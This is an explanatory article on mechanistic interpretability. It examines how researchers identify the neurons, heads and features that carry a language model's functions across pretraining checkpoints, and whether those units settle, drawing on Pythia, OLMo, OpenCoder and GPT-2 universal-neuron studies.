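# Which internal units carry a language model's functions during pretraining, and when they settle

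## Units, checkpoints and what it means to carry a function

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, they adjust its weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. Most developers publish only the final weights or nothing at all, but a few also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from many points in training. With checkpoints, anyone can examine which internal parts of the model do a given job early, midway and late in pretraining. A unit is any internal part that researchers can track: a neuron, a channel, an attention head or a learned feature.

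### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied a description that much later work uses. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers for that token) and passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, or feed-forward, block. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its own output:

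h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and F is the combined work of the two blocks. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary (a logit), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For Pythia-1B, a model that comes up often below, the whole thing looks like this:

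```
token
  ↓ embedding
residual stream: 2,048 numbers per token   (each number is a channel)
  + layer 1, attention block: 8 heads      (bring in information from other tokens)
  + layer 1, MLP block: 8,192 neurons      (work on this token alone)
  + layers 2 to 16, same design
  ↓ unembedding
probability of every possible next token
```

An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the stream at the current one. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. Its input vector k determines when it fires, and its output vector v determines what it adds to the stream. For a stream x, its activation is m = σ(k·x), where σ is a nonlinear function, and it writes m·v. (OLMo-7B and OpenCoder-1.5B use a gated variant, in which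 m is the product of two terms computed from x.) Pythia-1B has 131,072 neurons, compared with 128 heads and 2,048 channels.

A channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. Channels matter mainly because trained models develop massive activations, which are enormous values at a few fixed coordinates. A feature is a direction in activation space rather than a component in the diagram. A separate tool finds it, typically a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. One feature may spread over hundreds of neurons.

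### The checkpoint releases

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the Pythia models for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The suite now runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some early studies use older size names, such as Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, where "125M" is today's Pythia-160M. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These differ from the originals only in their seed, which sets both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, so researchers can use them to check whether a Pythia result holds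 across seeds or appears in only one run.

The Allen Institute for AI released two larger models, OLMo-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMo-7B (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*) is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. Hundreds of its checkpoints are public. OLMoE-1B-7B (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*) is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 small expert networks, and a learned router sends each token to only eight of them. Its checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart. OpenCoder-1.5B (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *OpenCoder*) is a model for programming code.

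A step isn't the same amount of training in each of these.

| Model | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens in all | Step 2,000 in tokens | Step 2,000 as share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.10 million | 143,000 | 300 billion | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.19 million | about 600,000 | about 2.5 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4.19 million | about 1.2 million | 5.1 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.2% |
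| OpenCoder-1.5B (before annealing) | 4.19 million | about 485,000 | 2.03 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.4% |

Newer releases train on even more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) also takes 4.19 million tokens per step but trains on 5.93 trillion in total, so step 2,000 is 0.14% of the way through its training.

Comparing models by share of training can give a different result from comparing them by tokens seen. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that a variety of circuits (groups of units that jointly perform a task) form in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The same token counts are up to 3% of Pythia's training but at most 0.2% of OLMoE's. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracks OpenCoder from step 1,000, when it has seen 4.19 billion tokens, the same number Pythia has seen at step 2,000. Yao, Boguraev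 and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that Pythia-1B and Pythia-410M already handle subject–verb agreement well by that point. Much of the first formation of units in OpenCoder therefore probably happened before the earliest checkpoint anyone has measured.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, differs too. It declines over most of training in Pythia and OLMo-7B, but in OpenCoder it stays constant from step 2,000 until a short final phase called annealing. If units stop changing late in a Pythia run, smaller adjustments may be part of the reason.

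### Four ways to carry a function

Researchers call a unit important, or responsible for a function, on at least four different grounds.

A unit may carry a function in the sense that it responds selectively to it. Wilam takes a piece of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", and computes each neuron's average activation on prompts where the keyword plays its grammatical role, then subtracts its average where the same token appears outside that role. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences count as the carrying units. In OpenCoder, that is 7,373 of 147,456 neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), Wilam's companion paper, calculates that total from 24 layers of 6,144 neurons. This measure shows where information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it.

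A unit may stand out simply because its activation is large. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) divides the largest absolute value in the residual stream after a layer by the median absolute value there. A high ratio identifies a channel at some token position without reference to any task.

It may have a high attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to a particular output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, score a neuron v by the change in the log-probability of the correct token w when the neuron's output joins the residual stream x:

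I(v) = log p(w | x + output_v) − log p(w | x)

Scores calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.12 scores ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats. Yao and colleagues instead use a gradient, multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the model's preference for the right verb form changes with that activation. This is roughly a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero, and it takes little compute because it covers every neuron at once. They treat the scores as hypotheses and check the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

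Or removing it may do damage. The effect of ablating a set of units S is the rise in loss:

ΔL(S) = L(model without S) − L(full model)

where the loss L is the average of −ln p(correct next token). A rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability that the model typically gives the right answer. This is the only one of the four measures that tests directly whether the working model depends on the unit. But "without S" turns out to need some care.

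### What to put in a unit's place

A network can't run with an activation missing, so an experimenter who removes a unit has to replace its activation with some other value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish several options in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Swapped-input ablation, which they call noising or resample ablation, replaces it with the unit's activation from a run on a different prompt.

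A neuron might have an activation of 3 after a plural subject and 2 after a singular one, for an average of 2.5. In a sentence with a plural subject, zero ablation changes the activation from 3 to 0, which removes the average activation as well as the information about number. Mean ablation changes it to 2.5, which removes only the information about number. Swapping in the value from the singular sentence changes it to 2, so later layers receive the signal for a singular subject. If that change alone tips the model towards the singular verb, the neuron is needed for the choice of verb and also largely determines it.

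*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and swapped-input ablation over zero ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model well outside its normal range of activations, while the other two remove only what varies across the chosen prompts. That is sensible for isolating a task, but it makes them nearly unable to detect a unit whose only function is to supply a constant, so whether a unit appears to matter can depend on which ablation is used. Massive activations are the clearest case. They barely vary from text to text, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues recount earlier findings that removing them can make a model fail while substituting their mean can leave it working.

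Even the mean and swapped-input versions of ablation can give different results. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues note that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling, done properly, averages the effects of many different swaps. In a nonlinear network, the effect of inserting the average may not match the average effect of the swaps. The choice of metric and comparison prompts also changes results, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out in its survey of earlier work. An ablation effect is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the ablation method, metric and comparison prompts used.

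### One at a time or together

Ablating units one at a time can miss units that carry a function, as a toy model shows. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the only possible continuations are "are" and "is". Neurons A and B each have activation 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. A later neuron C computes min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of A and B, and raises the logit of "are" above that of "is" by twice the result.

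| Neurons set to zero | Lead of "are" | Probability of "are" | Loss (nats) | ΔL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | – |
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.566 |

Removing either neuron alone suggests that it contributes nothing, but removing both shows that together they produce the whole effect. The other measures also disagree about this pair. Selective response identifies both neurons, while a gradient score identifies neither, because C is already saturated and a small change in a or b has no effect. Adding A's contribution to a stream that contains neither neuron's gives A the full 0.566.

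Something close to this happens in real models, where researchers have found backup heads that take over, usually only partially, when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from *The Hydra Effect* of about 0.7 of the lost effect, and argue that the remaining 0.3 is usually enough to detect the original component. Measured as loss, the remaining share can be smaller. If B were inactive until A was removed and then supplied 70% of A's contribution, the lead would fall from 2 to 1.4 and the loss would rise by only 0.093 nats, about a sixth of the rise from removing both.

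Adding up the effects of removing each neuron alone can also overstate the damage. If C fired only with both inputs, removing either neuron or both would have the same effect, 0.566, and the sum would count it twice.

There are too many combinations of units to test them all. OpenCoder's neurons form nearly 11 billion pairs, and even more triples. In practice, researchers rank units by a score that is quick to compute, then ablate the top-ranked units together. Removing thousands of neurons is likely to hurt a model whichever ones they are, so Wilam subtracts the average damage from removing random sets of the same size. Without such a control, a large ΔL may be due more to how many units were removed than to which ones.

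### Three things that might settle

Wilam distinguishes three quantities that can be tracked across checkpoints. Behaviour is how well the model does the task, measured by loss or accuracy. Reliance is how much more performance drops after removing the units that currently carry the function than after removing a random set. Membership is which units carry the function at a given checkpoint.

The toy model shows that behaviour, reliance and the carrying units need not change together. If B has stopped responding to plurals at a later checkpoint, the model still gives "are" a probability of 0.88, so its behaviour is unchanged, but removing A now raises the loss by 0.566 nats, where before it had no effect. If two other neurons have instead taken over from A and B, behaviour and reliance would both look steady even though every carrying unit was new.

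The next-token loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it doesn't penalise any of this. Neuroscientists have seen something similar in living brains, where the neurons behind a stable behaviour change over days and weeks. They call this representational drift. But nothing forces a network to reshuffle units that already work, so it would be reasonable to expect training to leave them unchanged. The open question is whether behaviour, reliance and membership settle at the same time in a real language model, and if they don't, which of them keeps changing and for how long.

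## How to tell whether the important units have stayed the same

Membership in the set of important units takes more work to measure than behaviour or reliance. Researchers score every unit at each checkpoint, keep the highest-scoring ones and compare the resulting sets. They then subtract the differences expected from measurement noise alone and apply a rule to decide whether the remaining change has stopped. Several choices in this procedure can switch the conclusion between "settled" and "still changing".

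Matching units is easy within a single training run. Training changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so neuron 512 of layer 9 is the same unit at every checkpoint, and researchers can compare sets by index. (Learned features have no such index, so someone has to match them first.)

### Comparing two sets

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and researchers keep the 1,000 with the highest attribution scores. At the next checkpoint they score all the neurons again, and 300 of the original 1,000 are still in the top 1,000. For two sets A and B, each of size k:

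```
overlap         o = |A ∩ B| / k        = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30
turnover        1 − o                  = 0.70
Jaccard index   J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|  = 300 / 1,700 = 0.18
```

If two sets of k units have an overlap of o, they share ok members and their union has 2k − ok, so their Jaccard index is J = o/(2 − o). This is lower than the overlap except at 0 and 1, so papers that use different measures can't be compared directly. For example, a Jaccard index of 0.60 is the same result as an overlap of 0.75.

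Yao and colleagues let the number of neurons in their agreement circuit vary between checkpoints, so the sets they compare aren't always the same size. They divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set. If a set of 400 neurons shrinks to 40, all from the original set, this ratio is 1.00, although 90% of the original neurons are gone and the Jaccard index is 0.10. The ratio is a reasonable way to check whether the remaining neurons were in the original set, but it doesn't measure how many of the original neurons remain.

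Rank correlation avoids the cut altogether. Researchers rank all n neurons at both checkpoints, take the difference d between each neuron's two ranks, and compute Spearman's coefficient (this form assumes no ties):

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its drawback is that unimportant neurons make up most of the ranking. If the top 1,000 of 100,000 neurons swapped places with the next 1,000, each moving by 1,000 ranks, the old and new top 1,000 would have no neurons in common, but ρ would still be about 0.99999.

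### Chance and noise

Two unrelated sets will share some members by chance. If each contains a fraction p of all neurons, a member of one has probability p of being in the other, so the expected overlap is o = p and the expected Jaccard index is roughly J = p/(2 − p). In the example, p is 0.01, which gives an overlap of 0.01 and a Jaccard index of 0.005. The measured overlap of 0.30 is thirty times the chance level.

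That chance level assumes that every neuron was equally likely to make the set, which can be badly wrong. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) score a neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream, weighted by how strongly the router uses its expert. In their six models, a tenth of the experts hold 53% to 84% of the top 1% of neurons for a given kind of text. If all the selected neurons were spread evenly over the same tenth of the experts, two random sets would overlap by 0.10 instead of 0.01. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a second baseline that keeps the number of selected neurons in each expert the same, and the observed overlap exceeds it throughout.

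An untrained network provides another baseline, because even with random weights some neurons consistently respond more than others to particular tokens. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports that in an untrained copy of OpenCoder, the top 5% of neurons for a Python construct overlap by 0.28 between two sets of prompts, where chance is 0.05. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) also found that many of the neurons selected in a trained model were selected in a randomly initialised one. Some of the agreement between an early checkpoint and a late one may therefore have been there before any learning.

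Noise makes stable units look unstable. Suppose researchers score the first checkpoint twice, on two samples of text, and the two top-1,000 sets share only 600 neurons. The noise ceiling is then 0.60. Even an unchanged model would show a turnover of 0.40, so 0.40 of the 0.70 turnover between checkpoints is noise and 0.30 is change. Researchers can instead divide the overlap by the ceiling. The two checkpoints' sets share 0.30 of their neurons, and 0.30/0.60 is half of what they could have shared. Wilam subtracts noise when measuring how fast the set changes and divides by the ceiling when looking for a settling date.

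A ceiling of 0.60 is realistic. When Zhou and colleagues compared two samples of 64 documents from the same domain, such as code or medicine, the average overlap in their six models ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for the top 1% of neurons. Wilam's ceiling is higher, about 0.84 in the trained model, partly because the two sets of prompts use the same eight basic structures for each construct, placed in different surrounding code. *Calibrated concept profiles* also resamples the eight structures, which lowers the average ceiling to 0.74. So the share of turnover that counts as noise depends on what the experimenter varies.

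Subtracting the whole 0.40 can also remove too much, because if both checkpoints process the same text, they share some of the sampling error and it cancels out. A fairer comparison uses the first sample at one checkpoint and the second sample at the other.

A more direct test for real change is to check whether a neuron's importance changes in the same direction on fresh text. Zhou and colleagues did this for OLMoE, using pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which neuron rankings changed noticeably but routing barely changed. They picked the 1% of neurons whose share of a layer's importance had changed most on one set of documents. On a second set, 89% of these neurons had changed in the same direction, compared with 71% of all neurons. Noise alone would give about 50%, so at least the large changes are mostly real.

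### Choices that can reverse the verdict

A cutoff can make small changes in score look like turnover. A neuron ranked 990th has to fall only eleven places to leave the top 1,000, even if its score has hardly changed. Wilam estimates that a third of the turnover in OpenCoder comes from neurons narrowly crossing the cutoff. A looser cutoff increases the overlap expected by chance. If half of all neurons qualify, two unrelated sets will share about half their members. Researchers usually address these problems by repeating the analysis at several cutoffs. Wilam used six, giving sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and reached the same conclusion each time.

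How each score is scaled affects which neurons make the set. Wilam divides a neuron's response by its ordinary variation at similar positions in code. Under coarser definitions of "similar positions", the sets overlap with the originals by only 0.73 to 0.87. But scaling by token type alone changes turnover between checkpoints by at most 0.005. At least in this model, the list of neurons therefore depends more on the scaling than the estimate of how quickly the list changes does.

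The distance between checkpoints probably matters most when judging whether the important units have stayed the same. For OLMoE, Zhou and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints, which looks nearly stable. Their 34 checkpoints are about 36,000 steps apart on average, and the mean correlation between the first and the last is 0.34. A paper that reported only one of these correlations would give readers the wrong idea.

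It also matters whether researchers choose their neurons at the end of training and look back, or choose them early and look forward. Suppose a model has 21 checkpoints, and a random 10% of the set of important neurons is replaced between consecutive checkpoints, with no neuron ever returning. The set then changes at a constant rate and never settles.

| Checkpoint | Overlap with previous set | Looking forward: overlap with first set | Looking back: overlap with last set |
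|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The backward-looking curve always ends at 1.00 because the last set is compared with itself, so reaching 1.00 doesn't show that the model converged on that set. Looking back can show when the final units first became important, but showing that units stay important requires choosing them earlier in training and following them forward. Wilam also did this and found that 14% of the neurons chosen at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end.

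Choosing and testing units on the same text adds another bias, because the highest scores are partly due to luck and tend to drop when measured again. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this with their 240 OLMoE cases in which neurons changed while routing stayed steady. Each case compares two neighbouring checkpoints in one layer and one domain. They selected the cases on one set of documents and tested them on another, where 209 of the 240 met the same criteria.

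### Deciding that change has stopped

Before reading the OpenCoder data, Wilam wrote down a settling rule. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one that had seen 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, and counted a construct as settled once the share of neurons kept rose above 0.70 and stayed there through the end of the record. A second version used later checkpoints a fixed number of steps away. The rule produced settling dates that were measurement errors, and Wilam found two other errors in related measures.

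Twelve of the 169 constructs appeared to settle at the same point, 1.527 trillion tokens, because the record was about to end. Sets of important units are more alike at nearby checkpoints than at distant ones, and near the end of the record only nearby later checkpoints are left for comparison. For one construct, the share of units kept from a single checkpoint was 0.611 when compared with a later checkpoint at 1.56 times the tokens and 0.717 with one at 1.25 times, so the choice of later checkpoint was enough to move it over the threshold.

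The false result was even clearer in the annealing phase, where the rule counted all 169 constructs as settled at the first checkpoint. The whole phase adds only about 6% more tokens, so any two checkpoints in it are close together and nearly every reading starts above the 0.70 threshold. The rule still counted these constructs as settled because it didn't require a reading to start below the threshold and then cross it.

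A third error affected the size of a construct's response rather than its membership. Wilam had planned to use raw activations, but the code used standardised ones, which are divided by each neuron's ordinary variation. Because that variation shrinks during training, a response that falls from 3 to 2 while the variation falls from 1.5 to 0.8 seems to grow from 2.0 to 2.5. The standardised response rose for 144 constructs, while the raw response fell for 148. The response stopped changing earlier for common constructs than for rare ones, and the error also exaggerated this gap.

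The last error made the rate of change look constant. OpenCoder's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart early on but up to 91,000 steps apart later, and an early draft divided the later turnover by the number of steps to get a rate per 1,000 steps. This assumes that turnover grows in proportion to the number of steps, which can't hold for long because turnover can't exceed 1. Wilam's first repair fitted a curve that had to pass through zero change at zero steps. But two sets of prompts give different important units even at a single checkpoint, so the curve missed all the readings from checkpoints close together and implied a minimum rate that the data don't support. The final version subtracts the noise, then compares only pairs of checkpoints a similar number of steps apart. With this method, the rate of change keeps falling.

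The corrected rule is much stricter. It requires at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing and at least two checkpoints after it. The two ways of choosing partners must agree on the date, and the share kept must stay above the threshold at every available partner distance. None of the 169 constructs settles under this rule.

Wilam made these corrections after seeing the data, and they all make a settling date harder to obtain. To test whether the stricter rule could still detect settling, Wilam added artificial settlings to the measured turnover series at five dates between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, then ran the rule again. Some of the artificial settlings were abrupt and some gradual, and the noise came from the real series of other constructs. Wilam ran 338 trials for each combination of date and shape to estimate the rule's statistical power, which is the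 proportion of real effects it detects.

| Artificial settling | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any of the five dates | 99.1–99.4% |
| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None added | 0 of 338 falsely detected |

This makes the null result informative, within limits. If the neurons for a construct had settled abruptly at any date in that range, or gradually before about 500 billion tokens, the rule would almost certainly have detected it. The rule would have missed gradual settling in the last three quarters of training, because the settling would still have been under way when the record ended. The rule also applies to each set as a whole. If, say, a third of the neurons stayed the same permanently while the rest kept changing, the total would be well below 0.70 and the construct would count as unsettled.

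### A stable layer can have changing neurons

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) reported a well-known result that seems to contradict all this. In *Tending Towards Stability*, they followed five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and concluded that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training, or roughly the first 28,600 steps and 60 billion tokens.

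They ran each checkpoint on one batch of text and recorded what every attention and MLP block added to the residual stream. They then compared each block's output with the same block's output at the last checkpoint, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. With X and Y as tables of activations, one row per token and one column per channel, and each column shifted to have mean zero:

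CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA measures how much tokens that are similar to each other in X are also similar in Y. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Even a perfect CKA score would not show whether individual neurons had kept their functions, because the study did not measure individual neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, an MLP block adds 2,560 numbers to the residual stream at each token, and each number is a sum over 10,240 neurons. If two neurons exchanged their input and output vectors, the sums would be the same and CKA would be 1, although each neuron would now have the other's function. Training is unlikely to swap two neurons outright. It could more plausibly shrink one neuron's contribution gradually while increasing those of others that write in the same direction, and CKA would not detect that either.

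Applying CKA to the neurons' own activations wouldn't help, since rotating the activation space or reordering its units leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were comparing networks trained from different seeds, where there is no reason to expect neuron 512 in one to match neuron 512 in the other. CKA identified the corresponding layers of ten such image networks with 99.3% accuracy. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure that does respond to rotation, and so to how single neurons are tuned, but it is also unaffected by reordering, which is the change researchers want to detect between checkpoints of one run.

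CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's influence grows with the square of its variance. Suppose one direction has ten times the variance of each of ten others, so that it accounts for half the total. If training kept that direction and replaced the other ten with unrelated ones, CKA would still be 100/110, or 0.91. A few extreme tokens can also distort the score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving a single data point reduced the CKA of two identical representations to almost zero. Massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens, might therefore strongly affect CKA in language models.

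The scores are less decisive than the summary suggests. At 20% of training, the average CKA in Pythia-2.8B was 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. In a separate analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if it reached 0.45 by 10% of training. Without a noise ceiling, it's hard to say how far 0.8 is from "the same". The curves must also end at 1, as in the backward-looking column above, because every checkpoint is compared with the final one. The study does support the claim that whole layers reach roughly their final arrangement of tokens earlier in larger models.

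The important neurons can change even if they stay concentrated in the same layers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, selecting 200 neurons for each of three tasks. The selected neurons were concentrated in the same late layers in both versions, but only 8.5% to 29% of them were the same neurons. This comparison covers fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and some of the change is presumably noise.

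Zhou and colleagues tracked units of several sizes during pretraining itself. Between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints, the importance ranking of whole experts had a median correlation of 0.99, against 0.94 for neurons. An expert's importance is summed over 1,024 neurons, which averages out some noise, so experts would look steadier in any case. Over the full run, the ranking of experts also changed a great deal, with a correlation of 0.43 between the first and last checkpoints. The degree of specialisation held steady. After 20 billion tokens, the top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 71% between two samples from the same domain and by 21% between different domains, and this gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points throughout pretraining. OLMoE had distinct neurons for code and for medicine from the earliest checkpoint onwards, but a list of them made at 20 billion tokens would be a poor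 guide to which neurons mattered at five trillion.

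## Neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models

When researchers train the same model twice from different seeds, a few percent of the neurons in one copy have a close counterpart in the other that fires on the same tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) called these neurons universal in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They studied finished models. A follow-up experiment searched for universal neurons at several checkpoints and found that most of them stayed universal, which is the strongest neuron-level evidence that some units settle.

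### Excess correlation

Index numbers don't correspond across seeds, so researchers have to match neurons by what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that shared an architecture and training data but not a seed, and ran them all on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, the procedure goes like this:

1. Correlate its activations, token by token, with those of every neuron in the second model. Keep the highest correlation.
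2. Replace each layer of the second model with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating its activation space. Again keep the highest correlation.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, do the same with the other three models, and average the four differences.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

ϱ(i) = average over models m of [ max r(i, neurons of m) − max r(i, rotated neurons of m) ]

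Here r is the Pearson correlation. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will always be somewhat correlated by chance, and step 2 estimates how much. Step 2 also tests whether single neurons matter, because a rotation keeps the information in a layer but spreads each neuron's activity over many coordinates. If the two models had learned the same things along arbitrary directions, a rotated coordinate would match about as well as a real neuron.

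Suppose a neuron that fires on commas has an average best-match correlation of 0.80, which falls to 0.20 after rotation. Its excess correlation is the difference, 0.60. A second neuron with values of 0.80 and 0.40 would have an excess correlation of 0.40. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 as universal, so only the first would qualify. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

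In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small have the same number of layers and of neurons per layer. GPT-2 Small may be unusual, which matters because the checkpoint experiment used it.

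### What the recurring neurons respond to

Many universal neurons have functions that are easy to describe. The most common kind fires on a particular word or part of a word and is found mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical properties such as plurals, or topics such as medicine.

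In later layers, nearly all the universal neurons act directly on the prediction. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, and another lowers the probability of tokens containing an open parenthesis. A few have less obvious effects. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has unusually large weights but hardly favours any token over another, so a score based only on which tokens a neuron promotes would miss it. This neuron makes the residual stream larger just before the final normalisation, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

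Universal neurons also typically have larger weights than other neurons and fire rarely, with occasional strong activations. The inputs to other neurons are usually spread more like a bell curve. Universal neurons often have near-duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few of these duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones, or they may work as an ensemble whose individual errors average out.

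### Following them through training

The follow-up experiment applied the same idea to five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens of text. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, so the reported shares translate into these counts:

| Step | Share of training | Universal neurons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 4.74% | 1,750 |
| 200,000 | 50% | 5.56% | 2,050 |
| 300,000 | 75% | 5.71% | 2,100 |

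In the version of the write-up that describes three checkpoints, more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was more than 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two if the count starts at 0. This version describes the deeper layers as the most stable, while the other version, which describes five checkpoints, lists both early and deeper layers.

Eighty percent is far above the 5% to 6% expected by chance, and probably would be even if universal neurons were concentrated in a few layers. The result also looks very different from the continuing turnover that Wilam found among neurons for Python grammar in OpenCoder, although the two experiments select neurons differently.

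Neurons at both ends of the network may be stable because they are tied to the vocabulary, which doesn't change during training. A neuron in the first layers that detects one word is tied to the input vocabulary, and a neuron in the last layers that promotes years is tied to the output vocabulary. Neurons in the middle layers interact mostly with other parts of the network, which can change along with them.

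Even with this high retention rate, a fair number of the neurons at each later checkpoint could be new. If exactly 80% of the 1,750 neurons at step 100,000 kept their status, they would make up 1,400 of the 2,050 at step 200,000, and the other 650, almost a third, would be new. At the same retention rate, about a fifth of the neurons at step 300,000 would be new since step 200,000.

The growth in the total is harder to interpret. The universal share rose by about one percentage point from the first checkpoint to the last. But Gurnee and colleagues, using twenty times as much text, measured a share of 4.16% in finished GPT-2 Small models, about one and a half points below the figure for step 300,000. Universal neurons might have become rarer in the last quarter of training, but it seems likelier that the choice of text or some detail of the procedure affects the measured share as much as 200,000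 steps of training do.

### Whether the models depend on them

Ablating the universal neurons significantly affected the models' predictions, as measured by cross-entropy loss. This suggests that the neurons help the models function and don't merely recur across them.

A fair test of whether universal neurons contribute more than others removes equal numbers of each. At step 300,000 there are about 2,100 universal neurons and almost 34,800 others. Removing all the others would delete nearly 95% of the model's neurons, and it would be very surprising if that did little damage. The control should instead remove about 2,100 non-universal neurons from the same layers as the universal ones, matched for weight size, because removing neurons with large weights may do more damage whether or not they have counterparts in other seeds.

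The choice between zero and mean ablation could also change the comparison. A universal neuron that rarely fires is already near zero on most tokens, while many other neurons are active much more often, so setting them to zero removes a larger average contribution.

Gurnee and colleagues found both near-duplicate neurons and pairs of neurons that cancel each other out in GPT-2, so testing universal neurons one at a time would not settle the question either.

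### A lasting status and a lasting function

A neuron counts as persistent if it is universal at two checkpoints, even if it does different things at each. For example, it could fire on commas at step 100,000 and on semicolons at step 300,000, as long as the other seeds had matching neurons at each checkpoint. A complete switch like this seems unlikely for a neuron with large weights and a clear function. A partial change seems more plausible, such as a comma neuron that gradually stops responding to commas inside numbers.

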